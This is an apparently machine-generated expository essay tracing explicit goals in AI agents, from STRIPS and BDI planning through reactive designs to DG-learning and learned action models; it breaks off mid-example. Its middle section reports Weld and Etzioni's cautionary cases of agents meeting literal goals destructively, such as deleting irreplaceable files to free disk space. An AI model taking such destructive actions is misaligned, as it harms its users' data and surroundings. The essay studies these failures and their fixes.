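# Can AI agents keep explicit goals when their world models are learned?

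## What is an explicit goal, and what can an inspector learn from it?

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Some agents have an explicit goal, which is a description of what the agent should bring about. The agent stores this description separately from the rest of the program and uses it to choose actions. Many agents have no explicit goal. For example, a vacuum robot that turns whenever it bumps into a wall may clean a floor well, even though no part of its program describes a clean floor.

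Explicit goals were normal in symbolic AI, which uses representations people can read, such as logical formulas. Programmers also hand-wrote the agent's world model, meaning whatever the agent uses to predict the consequences of its actions. Symbolic agents later lost ground to systems that learn from data. Several recent designs combine a learned world model with a designated place for a goal, but it is far from obvious that a goal in that place can do what a formula did in the older agents. To judge that, one first needs to know what the formula did and how much a person learned by reading it.

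### A crate, a dock and a plan

Suppose a warehouse robot has to bring a crate to a loading dock. In *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) set out a notation for problems like this while they were still writing the STRIPS program.

A state is a set of facts that hold at one moment. The starting state here has two, robot_at(charger) and at(crate, shelf). The goal is the formula at(crate, dock), and a state satisfies it if the formula follows from the facts in that state. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can take it, and effects, which consist of facts to delete and facts to add. Two actions are enough for the warehouse, and both stay close to the 1970 originals:

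```
goto(x, y)
  precondition:  robot_at(x)
  delete:        robot_at(x)
  add:           robot_at(y)

push(u, x, y)
  precondition:  at(u, x), robot_at(x)
  delete:        at(u, x), robot_at(x)
  add:           at(u, y), robot_at(y)
```

In the simplest case, taking action a in state s gives the state s′ = (s − Delete(a)) ∪ Add(a). Any fact on neither list stays the same. Nilsson and Fikes adopted this convention because an earlier system needed special axioms to state which facts an action leaves unchanged, such as that boxes stay put when the robot moves.

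A planner is a procedure that searches for actions whose predicted outcome meets the goal. The STRIPS planner starts from the difference between the present state and the goal. The fact at(crate, dock) is missing, and the only action that can add it is push(crate, x, dock). That action needs the crate and the robot in the same place x. The crate is at the shelf, so x has to be the shelf, but the robot is at the charger. The action goto(charger, shelf) closes that gap, and its own precondition already holds. The plan is therefore:

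1. goto(charger, shelf)
2. push(crate, shelf, dock)

A person who wants the crate somewhere else can change one word of the goal and rerun the search without editing the actions. A goal slot is an input like this one, which holds the agent's goal and which a person can change without retraining anything.

The goal specifies only how the plan must end, and the model determines which steps are allowed along the way. In Nilsson and Fikes's worked example, object B is at place b and object C is at place c, and the robot has to get B to place k and C anywhere except c. In the solution, the robot goes to c, pushes C to b, where B is still standing, and then pushes B to k. The model allows both objects to be at b because it has a formula that rules out one object in two places, but none that rules out two objects in one place. The goal formula is the same whether "b" names a whole corner of a room,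 which makes the plan sensible, or a single pallet space, which makes the objects collide.

### Vocabulary, grounding and dynamics

Splitting the world model into three parts helps locate a fault like that one. The vocabulary is the set of variables or predicates used to describe a state. The grounding is the procedure that determines from observations which of those descriptions are true. The dynamics predict how states change when the agent acts.

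| Part | In the warehouse | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | at, robot_at, crate, dock | There is no predicate for "upright", so no goal can require it |
| Grounding | Code that turns a position reading into at(crate, dock) | The crate stands in the aisle and at(crate, dock) comes out true |
| Dynamics | The delete and add lists of goto and push | The crate is too heavy to move and the model predicts that it moves |

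Nilsson and Fikes wrote out the vocabulary and dynamics of their example in full, but they say only that the predicates "have the obvious interpretation". They distinguish an operator, which is the description that the planner manipulates, from its associated routine, which is the software that moves the robot. The notation doesn't guarantee that the pushing routine produces the effects in the operator's add list.

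### Run-time goals and training objectives

A designer can also train an agent to move crates to the dock. In reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a reward function, which gives each state or step a number. A training algorithm then searches for a policy, a mapping from states to actions, that collects as much reward as possible over time. *A Survey of Knowledge-based Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Zhang and Sridharan, 2020) describes execution as repeatedly invoking the policy and carrying out the action it returns. The agent does not use the reward function at that stage.

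Suppose the designer gave the robot one point for every crate that reached the dock, and training went flawlessly. If an engineer now changes the reward function to reward deliveries to the shelf instead, the robot's behaviour stays the same until someone retrains it. "Its goal is to bring crates to the dock" describes an input that the STRIPS planner uses on every run, but for this robot it is either a statement about its training or a guess about its future behaviour.

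A reward function can nevertheless serve as an explicit goal, as long as the agent still uses it when choosing actions. Zhang and Sridharan also describe model-based methods, which learn the dynamics and the rewards from experience and then pass both to a planning algorithm. If the agent keeps using the reward function whenever it plans, a person can replace that function and expect a different plan.

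### How a belief-desire-intention agent holds a goal

A STRIPS planner receives one goal and finishes when it has a plan. A warehouse robot has to manage several goals during a shift, adopting new ones and dropping old ones as the warehouse changes. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents were the main symbolic approach to this problem. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) gives the usual definitions. Beliefs are the agent's information about itself and its environment, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. A "belief" here is a database entry, and the term doesn't imply that the agent has a mind.

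Most BDI agents choose plans from a library written by a programmer instead of searching for plans from scratch. Each plan has a trigger, a condition on the agent's beliefs (the guard) and a sequence of steps. *The “Why did you do that?” Button* (Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) gives a simplified account of how one BDI language, Gwendolen, runs such a library. Every intention is a stack of things to do. When the instruction to add the goal at(crate, dock) reaches the top of a stack, the interpreter checks the agent's beliefs. If at(crate, dock) is already among them, the interpreter removes the instruction and the robot leaves the crate alone. Otherwise, the interpreter places the goal above the instruction and picks a plan whose trigger matches and whose guard holds. When the steps of that plan are done, the instruction returns to the top and the interpreter repeats the check.

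Under these rules, an agent keeps a goal if a plan finishes without the desired effect, and removes the goal once it believes the goal holds. Programmers can also make a Gwendolen agent drop a goal outright, but the simplified rules omit this feature.

Other BDI languages define success differently. *Debugging Agent Programs with “Why?” Questions* (Winikoff, 2017) formalises AgentSpeak so that a goal succeeds when some plan for it has completed all its steps, and fails when every applicable plan has failed or there was none. The interpreter never checks whether a described state has come about. The paper's example agent collects coloured blocks, and its goal is the single word "deliver". An inspector who reads this goal learns little, because the next colour to deliver is in the beliefs and the procedure is in the plans. Goals in BDI programs thus range from full descriptions of an end state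 to task names, and an inspector can learn much from the goal alone only when it is a full description.

### Asking the agent why

Every choice a BDI agent makes passes through its beliefs, goals and plans, so software can log them and answer questions from the log. Winikoff defines the answer to "why did you do this?" as an earlier point where the agent could have made a different choice that would not have led to the action. His system returns the nearest such point, and the programmer can then ask why the agent made that choice. Repeated questions end at the goal the programmer typed in, where the only answer left is that it was the initial goal.

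He tries this on a bug in the block-collecting agent. Four rooms hold a red, a blue, a blue and a yellow block, and the required order is red, yellow, blue. The agent delivers all three, but near the end, already holding one blue block, it walks to the other blue block and fails to pick it up. Four questions lead to the cause. The last answer is that the agent had believed since the start, correctly, that it was not holding that second block. The plan's guard checked only for that particular block, when it should have checked whether the agent was holding any block. The goal and the outcome were both correct. The questions exposed a mistake in the plan library, which reading the goal "deliver" would not have revealed.

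Koeman and colleagues adapted the method, originally for programmers, to end users. Their prototype shortens the chain of reasons unless the user asks for more, and it translates formulas into English using a dictionary that someone writes for each application. They tried it on an agent that guides an unmanned aircraft between the legs of an oil rig, choosing a route based on wind and risk tolerance. The agent's developers said the explanations would be useful to the intended users, who are experts in aircraft operation and inspection. This feedback was informal, and Koeman and colleagues say they did not run a full evaluation.

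A related proposal also covers actions that the agent has not taken. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, imagine a rover that patrols a store of radioactive waste. An inspector asks why it cannot go to a certain waypoint, the agent evaluates the instruction without carrying it out, and the inspector learns that the waypoint is too close to a storage drum. They had not yet built the system. They cite two user studies in which people often preferred explanations that mention the goal, but these had 30 and 38 participants. The researchers who ran the larger study suspected that its goal-based explanations did better because they were longer and more detailed.

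Dennis and Oren, from the same community, caution in *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue* that the root cause of a BDI agent's action is often difficult to understand, even though a person can read every belief, plan and event that went into it. They propose a dialogue in which the two sides reveal their versions of events bit by bit until they find where they diverge. An inspector can therefore use the agent's readable parts to explain an action, but the explanation may still be long.

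### Proving what the agent will try to do

Explanations concern one run at a time. Dennis and colleagues wanted guarantees over all runs, and they used model checking, an automated search through every possible execution of a program for one that violates a stated property. Their property language has operators for what an agent believes, what it has as a goal and what it intends. The goal operator is a plain lookup, true exactly when the formula is in the agent's set of goals. An intention requires in addition that the agent has selected a plan that can achieve the goal. For a rescue robot one can then write

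B found_human ⇒ ◇(B is_free ∨ I make_free)

where B stands for belief, I for intention and ◇ for "at some future moment". If the robot believes that it has found a trapped person, then eventually it either believes the person is free or intends to free them.

For the warehouse, one would like to prove ◇ at(crate, dock), meaning that the crate eventually gets to the dock. Dennis and colleagues replace statements like this with ones like ◇ B at(crate, dock), meaning that at some point the robot believes the crate is at the dock. They do the same for safety, replacing "nothing bad ever happens" with a statement about what the agent believes. They argue that a proof about the real world has to rest on a model of it, with assumptions buried so deep that users and even modellers may overlook them. So they have the model checker try every combination of incoming perceptions, whatever the world might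 do to produce them, and prove things about the agent's choices given those perceptions. They leave the effects of the agent's actions to a separate analysis of the control system.

If the proof succeeds, the agent will never deliberately choose what it believes to be unsafe, under any sequence of perceptions the check covers. This is a strong guarantee, which a human operator can seldom give, but it is narrow. As Dennis and colleagues acknowledge, the proof covers how the agent chooses given its beliefs, not whether those beliefs are true.

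### What reading, editing and relying on a goal require

"Inspectable" can mean that a person can read the agent's goal, that a person can edit it, or that the agent's behaviour follows the goal the person read. An agent can meet one of these conditions without the others.

Whether an inspector can understand a goal depends on the words used to write it. The formula at(crate, dock) is legible because a programmer chose words that warehouse staff use. If someone replaces "at" with "p7" and "dock" with "k3" throughout the program, the planner finds the same plan, but the reader learns nothing from the goal slot. The English dictionary in the prototype by Koeman and colleagues also relies on words a person chose. It attaches a sentence to a predicate, and the sentence is only as accurate as its author made it.

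Editing a goal also requires that the vocabulary contain the new goal and that the agent have some way of reaching it. Nobody can order this robot to deliver the crate upright, because its vocabulary can't express that goal. A planner that composes actions can take any goal in its vocabulary, provided that its dynamics cover the actions needed to reach it. A BDI agent needs a prewritten plan. If its library covers only the dock, an operator can enter at(crate, canteen) as the goal, but the agent will find no applicable plan.

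The third test is the hardest to pass, because it depends on the whole model and on a planner that actually uses the slot. Errors in the dynamics and errors in the grounding both break the link between goal and behaviour. If the crate is too heavy to push, the model predicts at(crate, dock) after the push, but a working sensor shows that the crate isn't there. The agent can act on this contradiction, and a Gwendolen robot will post the goal again. If the sensor is faulty, the agent may find no contradiction, because the reading that should expose the error is itself wrong.

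### What makes at(crate, dock) true

A few lines of code in the robot's software set the predicate at(crate, dock), perhaps making it true when the crate's measured position is within one metre of the dock's coordinates. Dennis and colleagues put such code in a separate component, an "abstraction engine" that turns continuous sensor data into the discrete beliefs the agent reasons with. Suppose the position sensor slips and every reading is now off by three metres. Although the content of the goal slot is unchanged, a crate three metres short of the dock now satisfies the goal, and a crate on the dock does not.

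All the tools described above still work after the slip. The formula is as legible as before, and an operator can still edit it. If asked why it stopped, the robot answers that the crate is at the dock, which is a correct report of its beliefs. The proof that the robot will eventually believe at(crate, dock) also remains valid, and the robot does come to believe it, but the crate is in the aisle. This kind of change, where the goal slot stays the same but different states satisfy the goal, is called meaning drift.

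In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this general difficulty the symbol grounding problem. Symbols that get their meaning only from other symbols never connect to the world, much as nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary alone. Adding more formulas about docks to the warehouse model would not help, because each new predicate would need grounding too.

One practical merit of hand-written grounding is that an engineer who suspects the sensor can open the code, find the one-metre threshold and test it with a tape measure. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest a similar check for operators, in which the rover could show a picture of whatever it reports as an obstacle so that a person can compare the belief with the evidence. This check covers one belief at a time and works only if someone looks at the picture.

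## Did explicit-goal agents fail because of their goals or their world models?

Planners like the one in the warehouse were once the standard way to give a robot purposeful behaviour. Most systems that learn from data store no formula like at(crate, dock), and one explanation for the change blames the world model and acquits the goal:

1. Symbolic agents stalled because people had to write their world models by hand.
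2. Their explicit goals were not the problem.
3. A learned world model can therefore replace the handwritten one, and the explicit goal can stay where it was.

Researchers in the 1980s and 1990s wrote at length about why explicit-goal agents were failing. Their papers support the claim that handwritten world models were at fault, but they also criticized the goals more than this argument allows.

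### Writing down facts

Expert systems are programs that give advice in a narrow field, such as diagnosing infections, using handwritten rules collected from specialists. They easily surpassed the general-purpose problem-solvers of the 1960s and 1970s, according to *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), a report from AI100, a long-running study of AI at Stanford University. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, overtook hand-tuned methods only in the 2010s, when it had big data sets and faster processors.

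The builders of expert systems had noticed two weaknesses long before that. One was the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, a phrase usually credited to Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford. A programmer had to get every rule from a specialist and write it into the code, which took an enormous amount of labour. The other was brittleness, meaning that a program failed on problems its builders had not foreseen, usually without any sign that the problem was beyond its knowledge.

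Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, proposed to solve both problems by writing down far more knowledge. The Cyc project was to spend a decade building a large knowledge base of encyclopaedic facts and the common sense that an encyclopaedia takes for granted, such as the fact that an object can't be in two places at once. Nilsson and Fikes had to write that fact into their STRIPS model as a formula. A program that ran out of specialist rules could use this general knowledge or draw an analogy with a distant field. If it had already matched bacteria to enemy soldiers and infection to invasion, for example, it could take a military rule about infiltrators and suggest a medical counterpart. Lenat and colleagues also expected the knowledge base to become easier to extend as it grew, because a programmer could copy a similar entry and edit it.

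An example from Lenat and colleagues suggests why the labour was so hard to reduce. They wanted to record that grebes have small wings, which could mean small in absolute size, small compared with the wings of other aquatic birds, or small compared with the rest of the grebe. They found six readings, and each needed its own kind of entry. The intended reading was the most complex: the ratio of wing size to body size is smaller in grebes than in typical aquatic birds. Almost every round of work added new kinds of entry like these, so the team was still inventing its vocabulary while entering the facts.

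This is only indirect evidence about robots, since most expert systems gave advice and did not plan actions. But a problem similar to the grebe one arises in the warehouse, where someone has to decide whether "at the dock" means inside the bay, touching the platform or within a metre of a coordinate.

The Cyc team accepted the first premise but would have rejected the conclusion. They had considered machine learning as a way around the bottleneck, but decades of work on it and similar methods had convinced them that it would not scale up without starting from a large base of real-world knowledge. They believed that the more a program already knew, the more it could learn, so people had to write the first large part of that knowledge by hand. The later success of deep learning is strong evidence against their forecast.

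### Writing down what actions do

Describing how actions change facts brought further difficulties. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem: in ordinary logic, an axiom about what an action changes does not imply that everything else stays the same. An axiom that pushing the crate puts it at the dock does not imply that a second crate is still on its shelf or that the lights are still on. A programmer needs a further axiom for each pair of an action and a fact it leaves unchanged, so 50 actions and 200 facts could require close to 10,000 of them.

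STRIPS doesn't need those axioms, because any fact an action doesn't list stays the same, but each action must list all of its effects. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, give the standard example, an action that moves block A from block B to block C. Whoever writes the action must record both that A is no longer on B and that the top of B is now clear, even though the second fact follows from the first. Weld and Etzioni call this unpalatable but normal practice. In the warehouse, if a worker leaves a hand scanner on top of the crate and the push action doesn't mention scanners, the model predicts that the crate will move to the dock while the scanner stays at the shelf.

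The qualification problem is that however many preconditions the author lists for an action, it is easy to think of another. A robot can push a crate if the two are in the same place, unless a wheel has jammed, the floor is wet, the crate is bolted down or somebody is standing in the way.

In *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), a set of draft notes, McCarthy listed both problems among the obstacles to building AI on logic. He remained optimistic, though he thought that solving them all might take a long time. The notes responded to *A critique of pure reason* (1987) by McDermott, who had lost that optimism. Hayes had proposed in 1978 that researchers write out everyday physical knowledge in first-order logic, without worrying yet about the programs that would use it. McDermott argued that this effort had produced little because it wrongly assumed that a great deal of reasoning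 is deductive. Jon Doyle of Carnegie Mellon largely agreed in his commentary, *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* (1987).

A warehouse worker who pushes the crate expects it to arrive without having proved that no wheel will jam. A deduction that it will arrive needs that assumption as a premise, and nobody could write down every such premise. If McDermott was right, hiring more programmers would not have rescued the project. His objection doesn't apply to a model that only predicts where the crate will probably end up, whether a person wrote the model or a program learned it. The first premise therefore needs to be amended to say that the trouble came partly from the demand for proof and partly from the labour of writing the model.

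### Recognising the crate

Even a flawless set of facts and actions has to connect with what the robot's sensors register. Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, made this one of their four objections to treating a plan as a program that a simple executive carries out. A plan may contain the action PUT-ON(A, B), but this notation leaves out the work of finding which objects in front of the executive are A and B. That work is easy if every object carries a bar code, but suitcases at an airport and cars in a parking lot are often hard to tell apart, and almost any piece of knowledge might help.

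Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2025) describe the same difficulty in *Rationally Engineering Rational Robots*. They say that engineering by hand worked very well for space missions and nuclear reactors, where the input signals are fairly simple and the programmers understand the possible situations in detail. A household robot has to interpret camera images in homes its designers have never seen, and people do not know explicitly enough how they interpret images to write a program that does it. Explicit-goal planners stayed in use where someone could write the model. For example, NASA's Remote Agent planned from goals aboard the Deep Space 1 probe in 1999.

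The criticism of handwritten models thus holds for their vocabulary, grounding and dynamics. The space probe is useful evidence because its planner also worked from explicit goals, but engineers could describe its world in advance, which they cannot do for a household robot.

### Search and surprise

Other causes of the retreat don't fit neatly under either goals or world models. The most important was the amount of computation that search requires. If ten actions are possible at every step, there are 10^20 sequences of twenty steps, and a planner needs some way to avoid trying most of them. David Chapman proved in 1987 that planning is undecidable in general, so no procedure is certain to settle every planning problem. Kaelbling (1988), in *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications*, cites his work and adds that even simpler forms of planning are highly intractable. Agre and Chapman report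 that these results quickly get worse as action descriptions become more realistic.

In 1994, Tom Bylander showed that for plain STRIPS problems with a finite list of facts, deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. These results are about the worst case, and many practical planning problems are far easier. But a robot in a busy corridor can't wait to find out whether its problem is one of the easier ones.

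A learned model doesn't shrink this search, and it can make each step slower, since a prediction may require running a neural network where STRIPS only deleted and added a few facts. Some of the planning time also came from letting people change the goal. If the goal is fixed, the designer can do the search before the robot leaves the factory, but if an operator can enter any goal at any moment, the search has to wait until the goal arrives.

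The other general complaint was about uncertainty. Weld and Etzioni list the usual assumptions of classical planning: the agent has complete and correct information about the starting state, nothing but the agent changes the world, and every action has a fully predictable effect. Kaelbling thought these assumptions unrealistic for most real domains, partly because robots act through commands like "set the left wheel velocity to 200", not at the level of going through a door.

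Agre and Chapman added that surprises can be welcome. Someone walking to the kitchen for a pen may find the door closed, but may also see a pen on a desk just outside. A system that replans when a step fails will deal with the door but is likely to miss the pen, because no step has failed. They compared such systems to a driver who waits to hit something before changing direction.

Learned models do help here, since they can assign probabilities to outcomes and improve with experience. But with probabilities, a yes-or-no goal seems inadequate. Suppose one plan gets the crate to the dock 90% of the time and a slower plan gets it there 99% of the time. The formula at(crate, dock) does not specify how much delay the extra reliability is worth.

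### A goal that permits the wrong plan

The second premise is weaker. Weld and Etzioni describe a construction robot that is told to fill a pothole and does so, but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. They also describe a software agent that meets its goal of bringing disk use below 90 per cent by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up.

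Weld and Etzioni keep the classical assumptions throughout their formal treatment, so the agent in these cases has a complete and correct world model. It would accurately predict the missing documents, and the plan would still count as a success because the goal covers only disk use. The mistake is in what the goal leaves out, so no improvement in the world model, learned or handwritten, would have changed the outcome.

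Their remedy was to give the planner a second kind of statement, which limits how it may reach its goal. For the disk they write:

dont-disturb(written_to_tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

This applies to every f, and it forbids any action that makes the statement in brackets false where it was true at the start. A file that has a copy on tape may go, and a file without one must stay. Suppose the planner considers deleting paper.tex. The deletion would make isa(paper.tex, file) false, so it breaks the constraint unless a tape copy exists. The planner has four possible responses to a threat of this kind:

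- It can go ahead if the threatening effect was already true at the start. Here it was not, because the file exists.
- If the effect only occurs under some condition, it can make sure that the condition is false. Deletion has no such condition.
- It can add a step that keeps the constraint true, in this case copying the file to tape first.
- It can give up the action and look for another way to free space.

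If no plan respects the constraint, the agent refuses the order. A weaker kind of statement, restore, requires the agent to tidy up when it has finished, for example by recompressing any files it had to expand. A direct order can override restore but not the safety constraint. Checking each new action takes little computation, and the amount grows with the number of effects times the length of the constraint.

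This repair adds only explicit, readable statements in the planner's own vocabulary and leaves the goal slot in place. Weld and Etzioni even argue against dropping explicit goals in favour of agents that simply react to their surroundings. Engineers would have to make such an agent safe for each goal separately, and again for every user with a different idea of harm, whereas one written constraint covers every goal.

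They did not claim that the scheme was the right way to define harm. Its weakness in the pothole case is that someone has to think of oil slicks beforehand, and the model has to include a term for them. The knowledge acquisition bottleneck therefore recurs in the goals, where the missing knowledge is about what people care about.

### Goals that could not rank or last

A classical goal divides outcomes into those that satisfy it and those that don't. If one plan delivers the crate in three minutes but dents it, and another takes ten minutes and leaves it intact, both satisfy the goal at(crate, dock), so the goal can't be used to choose between them. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, concluded that such goals are not a sufficient basis for choosing actions. Utilities are a better basis because they give each outcome a number, which lets an agent trade speed against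 damage.

Planning with utilities also takes more computation. A planner with a goal can stop at the first plan that works, but a planner with a utility function is looking for the best plan and, as Weld and Etzioni point out, may have to examine every plan in the worst case. Wellman and Doyle therefore kept goals and defined them in terms of preference. Roughly, an agent with a goal prefers outcomes in which the goal holds, other things being equal. Under this definition, the order to fill the pothole does not imply that a smooth road is worth an oil slick, because other things are not equal when there is a slick.

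STRIPS goals also cannot express a requirement such as keeping an aisle clear all day, because they describe only how a plan must end. By 1988, Kaelbling had addressed this limitation in Gapps, her language for specifying robot behaviour. Gapps has goals of achievement, written ach(p), for making p true as soon as possible, and goals of maintenance, written maint(p), for keeping p true as long as possible once it holds. The two are related by negation, since not achieving p amounts to maintaining not-p.

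Gapps also lets a programmer put goals in order of importance. In one example, a robot must avoid crashing, get a block into a certain room and avoid bothering people, in that order. Usually it can push the block itself and satisfy all three. If the block is stuck in a corner, the robot can't push it without driving into a wall, so it drops the least important goal and asks a person to move the block.

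So the goal languages were too weak, and designers found ways to strengthen them while keeping the goals readable to people. This counts against the claim that the goals were fine, but it gives no reason to think that storing a goal separately was a mistake.

### Objections to plans

Some critics questioned the need for plans as well as the accuracy of models. Chapman, in a 1989 reply to the AI researcher Matthew Ginsberg, recalled that he and several others had independently realised in 1985 that activity doesn't require plans. To demonstrate this, he and Philip Agre built Pengi, which plays a video game where a penguin kills bees by kicking ice cubes at them.

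Agre and Chapman describe a position in which no cube lines up with the bee. A planner would work out four steps: walk to one cube, kick it against a second so that it stops in line with the bee, walk round it, and kick it again. Pengi may do the same things without having a four-step plan. Its central part is a circuit whose output depends only on its current input. It recognises an arrangement of cubes that makes the first kick promising. Later it recognises a cube in line with the bee and kicks it because the kick looks likely to hit.

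Agre and Chapman insist that Pengi's activity is directed toward goals, such as killing certain bees and keeping away from others. But those goals are built into its wiring, and an engineer who wanted the penguin to spare the bees would have to redesign the circuit. Pengi does without plans, but its builders still had to wire it by hand. They admit that it regularly does silly things in situations for which they haven't yet wired it, a weakness close to the brittleness of an expert system.

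They thought plans were useful, and their account of how people use them is directly relevant to goals. Agre gave three people unfamiliar with the area one sentence of directions from his flat in Boston to the subway. All three arrived, although the directions left out a detour around a fence and relied on a street with no sign. In their recordings of people playing video games together, a player told to "turn left" often went on to the next doorway first, or shot a monster on the right, and nobody thought the instruction had failed. Short instructions work between people because the listener fills in what the speaker left out, but the pothole robot did not fill in anything missing from the short instruction it received.

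Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, made the broadest attack. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he argued that a central model of the world gets in a robot's way, because the robot can sense the world itself. He built robots from layers that each connected sensing to action and needed no central store of goals. Learning the central model would not have met his objection, since he wanted to do without one.

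Brooks, Agre and Chapman mainly criticized world models and plans. Their designs also dropped explicit goals, because those goals had been inputs to the modeling and planning components they removed.

### Where the objective went

An agent without a goal slot still does what somebody wanted, so the objective must have gone somewhere. The Gapps compiler shows one destination step by step. The programmer writes a top-level goal and a set of rules that reduce goals to simpler ones. In the warehouse, a rule and its compiled form might look like this:

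```
rule
  to achieve at(crate, dock):
    if the robot is behind the crate, push toward the dock
    otherwise, drive to the far side of the crate

compiled program
  behind(crate)       ->  push toward the dock
  not behind(crate)   ->  drive to the far side of the crate
```

The compiler turns the pairs of conditions and actions into a circuit. On every cycle, the circuit outputs the action for the first true condition, which takes the same short time however complicated the original goal was. Kaelbling stresses that all manipulation of symbolic goals happens during compilation. She used the method to write navigation programs for a mobile robot at SRI International, the research institute where she worked.

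Under her compiler's correctness result, every action in the compiled program "leads to" the goal. For a goal of achievement, this requires only that the goal can still come true after the action. A robot that circled the crate for an hour would meet this requirement, as long as the crate could still reach the dock afterwards. Kaelbling saw this weakness but could not find a good definition of progress for every domain.

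The goal remains readable in the source code, where a programmer can change it and recompile. The running robot has no goal to edit unless the programmer provides for one. Kaelbling shows how to do this by giving the robot a standing goal of following orders, with a rule for each type of order. An operator can then send a new destination while the robot is working. This restores an editable goal, but only for the kinds of command the programmer anticipated, much as a belief-desire-intention agent can pursue only goals for which its library has a plan.

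Preparing for everything in advance also takes memory. Marcel Schoppers had proposed computing, at programming time, a tree of plans from every possible starting situation. Kaelbling judged the results too large for practical domains. Ginsberg objected that such "universal plans" grow exponentially, so the exponential demand had moved from the robot's thinking time to its memory. He extended his criticism to Pengi, as Chapman reports in his reply.

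Reinforcement learning put the objective in the reward function, which a finished policy no longer uses. The designer knows what the reward numbers are for, but the agent receives only the numbers, which don't identify the objects in the goal, such as a crate. *Learning in Worlds with Objects*, by Kaelbling, Oates and colleagues, describes reward as "a special scalar input signal" correlated with the state of the environment.

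The loss of the goal slot was hard to notice on the tasks that made learning's reputation. AI100 cites the examples that Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, gave in 2019 of general methods outperforming built-in human knowledge: chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Each task has the same objective on every run. A Go program's goal is always to win, so its designers have little reason to give it a slot for other goals. Learned systems beat handwritten ones on these tasks, but those wins didn't test whether an editable goal was worth having.

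One line of work kept the goal as an input and learned the rest. Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, considered an agent whose goal keeps changing. Ordinary Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, estimates how much reward will follow each action in each state. The estimates belong to one reward function, and a new goal makes them out of date. Her method, DG-learning, stores a distance for every goal:

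DG(s, a, g) = the expected number of steps to reach state g after taking action a in state s

Suppose the agent takes action a in s and arrives in s′. For each goal g, it moves its estimate DG(s, a, g) toward 1 if s′ is g, and otherwise toward 1 + min over a′ of DG(s′, a′, g), which is one step plus the shortest estimated distance remaining. A single move therefore updates the estimates for every goal. In a warehouse with a hundred locations, a trip to the dock also teaches the robot something about reaching the shelf. When the goal changes, the agent looks up different entries and needs no retraining.

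Kaelbling reports that what the agent learned for one goal carried over well to others, and that DG-learning beat Q-learning in a moderately large artificial environment where actions had uncertain results. DG-learning's table grows with the number of states times the number of goals, so a larger world needs a shortcut. A 1996 survey of reinforcement learning by Kaelbling, Michael Littman and Andrew Moore compares one such shortcut to navigating a harbour, in a section called *Hierarchical Distance to Goal*. The designer divides the world into regions, each with a landmark at its centre. An agent far from its goal heads for the next landmark on the way, and uses detailed distances only once it is in the goal's region.

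DG-learning is a small result in an artificial world, but it is evidence against the view that learning and explicit goals exclude each other. The agent had a goal that a person could read and change, and nobody had written the world's dynamics for it. It learned distances to goals, without learning a model that predicts the next state, and used those distances to pursue the goal it was given.

### How much of the argument stands

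Handwritten world models were a bottleneck, and probably the largest single reason explicit-goal agents did not spread from controlled settings to ordinary ones. Search would have stayed computationally demanding even with a perfect model. The goals were also part of the problem, because an agent that pursued a goal literally could do damage even with a perfect model, and early goal languages could not express preferences or conditions the agent should maintain. There is a much stronger case that keeping the goal in a separate, readable place did not cause the failure. The only real drawback critics found in this separation was the time it takes to plan for a goal that arrives late.

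Opinion has shifted on whether planning at run time is worth the time it takes, and at least one researcher has changed her own view. In 1988 Kaelbling compiled goals away because robots had no time to plan. In 2025 Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez advocate planning at run time, with learned parts in the model. They concede that planning is slower than running a finished policy, but argue that a policy for a general-purpose robot would in effect have to contain the solutions to all the problems it could ever meet. They suggest storing solutions to common problems to regain some speed. Their argument is about design, and they present their approach as one of several ways to build such robots.

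The conclusion also doesn't fully follow, because it assumes that an engineer can replace the world model without affecting the goal. A goal such as at(crate, dock) is written in the model's vocabulary. If people supply that vocabulary and the agent learns only what happens when it pushes things, the goal can stay the same. If the agent learns the vocabulary too, the new model may contain nothing that corresponds to "at" or "dock", which would leave the old formula without a meaning. The early systems don't show what happens in that case, because people chose the vocabulary for all of them, including the one that learned.

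## What happens to a goal when only the dynamics are learned?

The most limited way to add learning to the warehouse robot is to have it learn only its dynamics, which here means the preconditions and effects of goto and push. People still choose the words used in its predicates ("at", "crate" and "dock"), and an engineer still writes the grounding code.

The goal keeps its meaning because learning doesn't change the code that checks whether the goal holds. If the robot wrongly learns that a push will move a crate bolted to the floor, the push fails and the position reading shows the crate still at the shelf. If the model instead leaves out something the robot can do, the planner may find no plan. Either way, the operator sees a failure, and at(crate, dock) describes the same states of the warehouse as before. Wrong dynamics can nevertheless cause harm as the robot acts.

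### Learning to push from three traces

*Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) gives an algorithm for this case, called safe action model (SAM) learning. It learns from traces, recordings of a person or another program operating the robot. Each step of a trace contains the state before an action, the action, and the state after it. "Lifted" means the algorithm learns about push(u, x, y) in general, so it applies what it learns from a trace with one crate to other crates.

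For each action, the algorithm lists every fact it can write using the action's own parameters, along with the negation of each fact. It starts with the most pessimistic model possible, in which everything on the list is a precondition and the action has no effects. No state can satisfy a fact and its negation together, so at this stage the planner can't use the action. The algorithm then does two things for every recorded step:

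1. It deletes each precondition that was false before the action, since the action evidently worked without it.
2. It adds as an effect everything that was false before the action and true after it.

Juba and colleagues illustrate this with a truck and a package, and the crate robot works the same way. Let its vocabulary also include lights_on, which is irrelevant to driving and pushing. The robot has three traces:

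- Trace 1, lights on: the crate is at the shelf and the robot does goto(charger, shelf).
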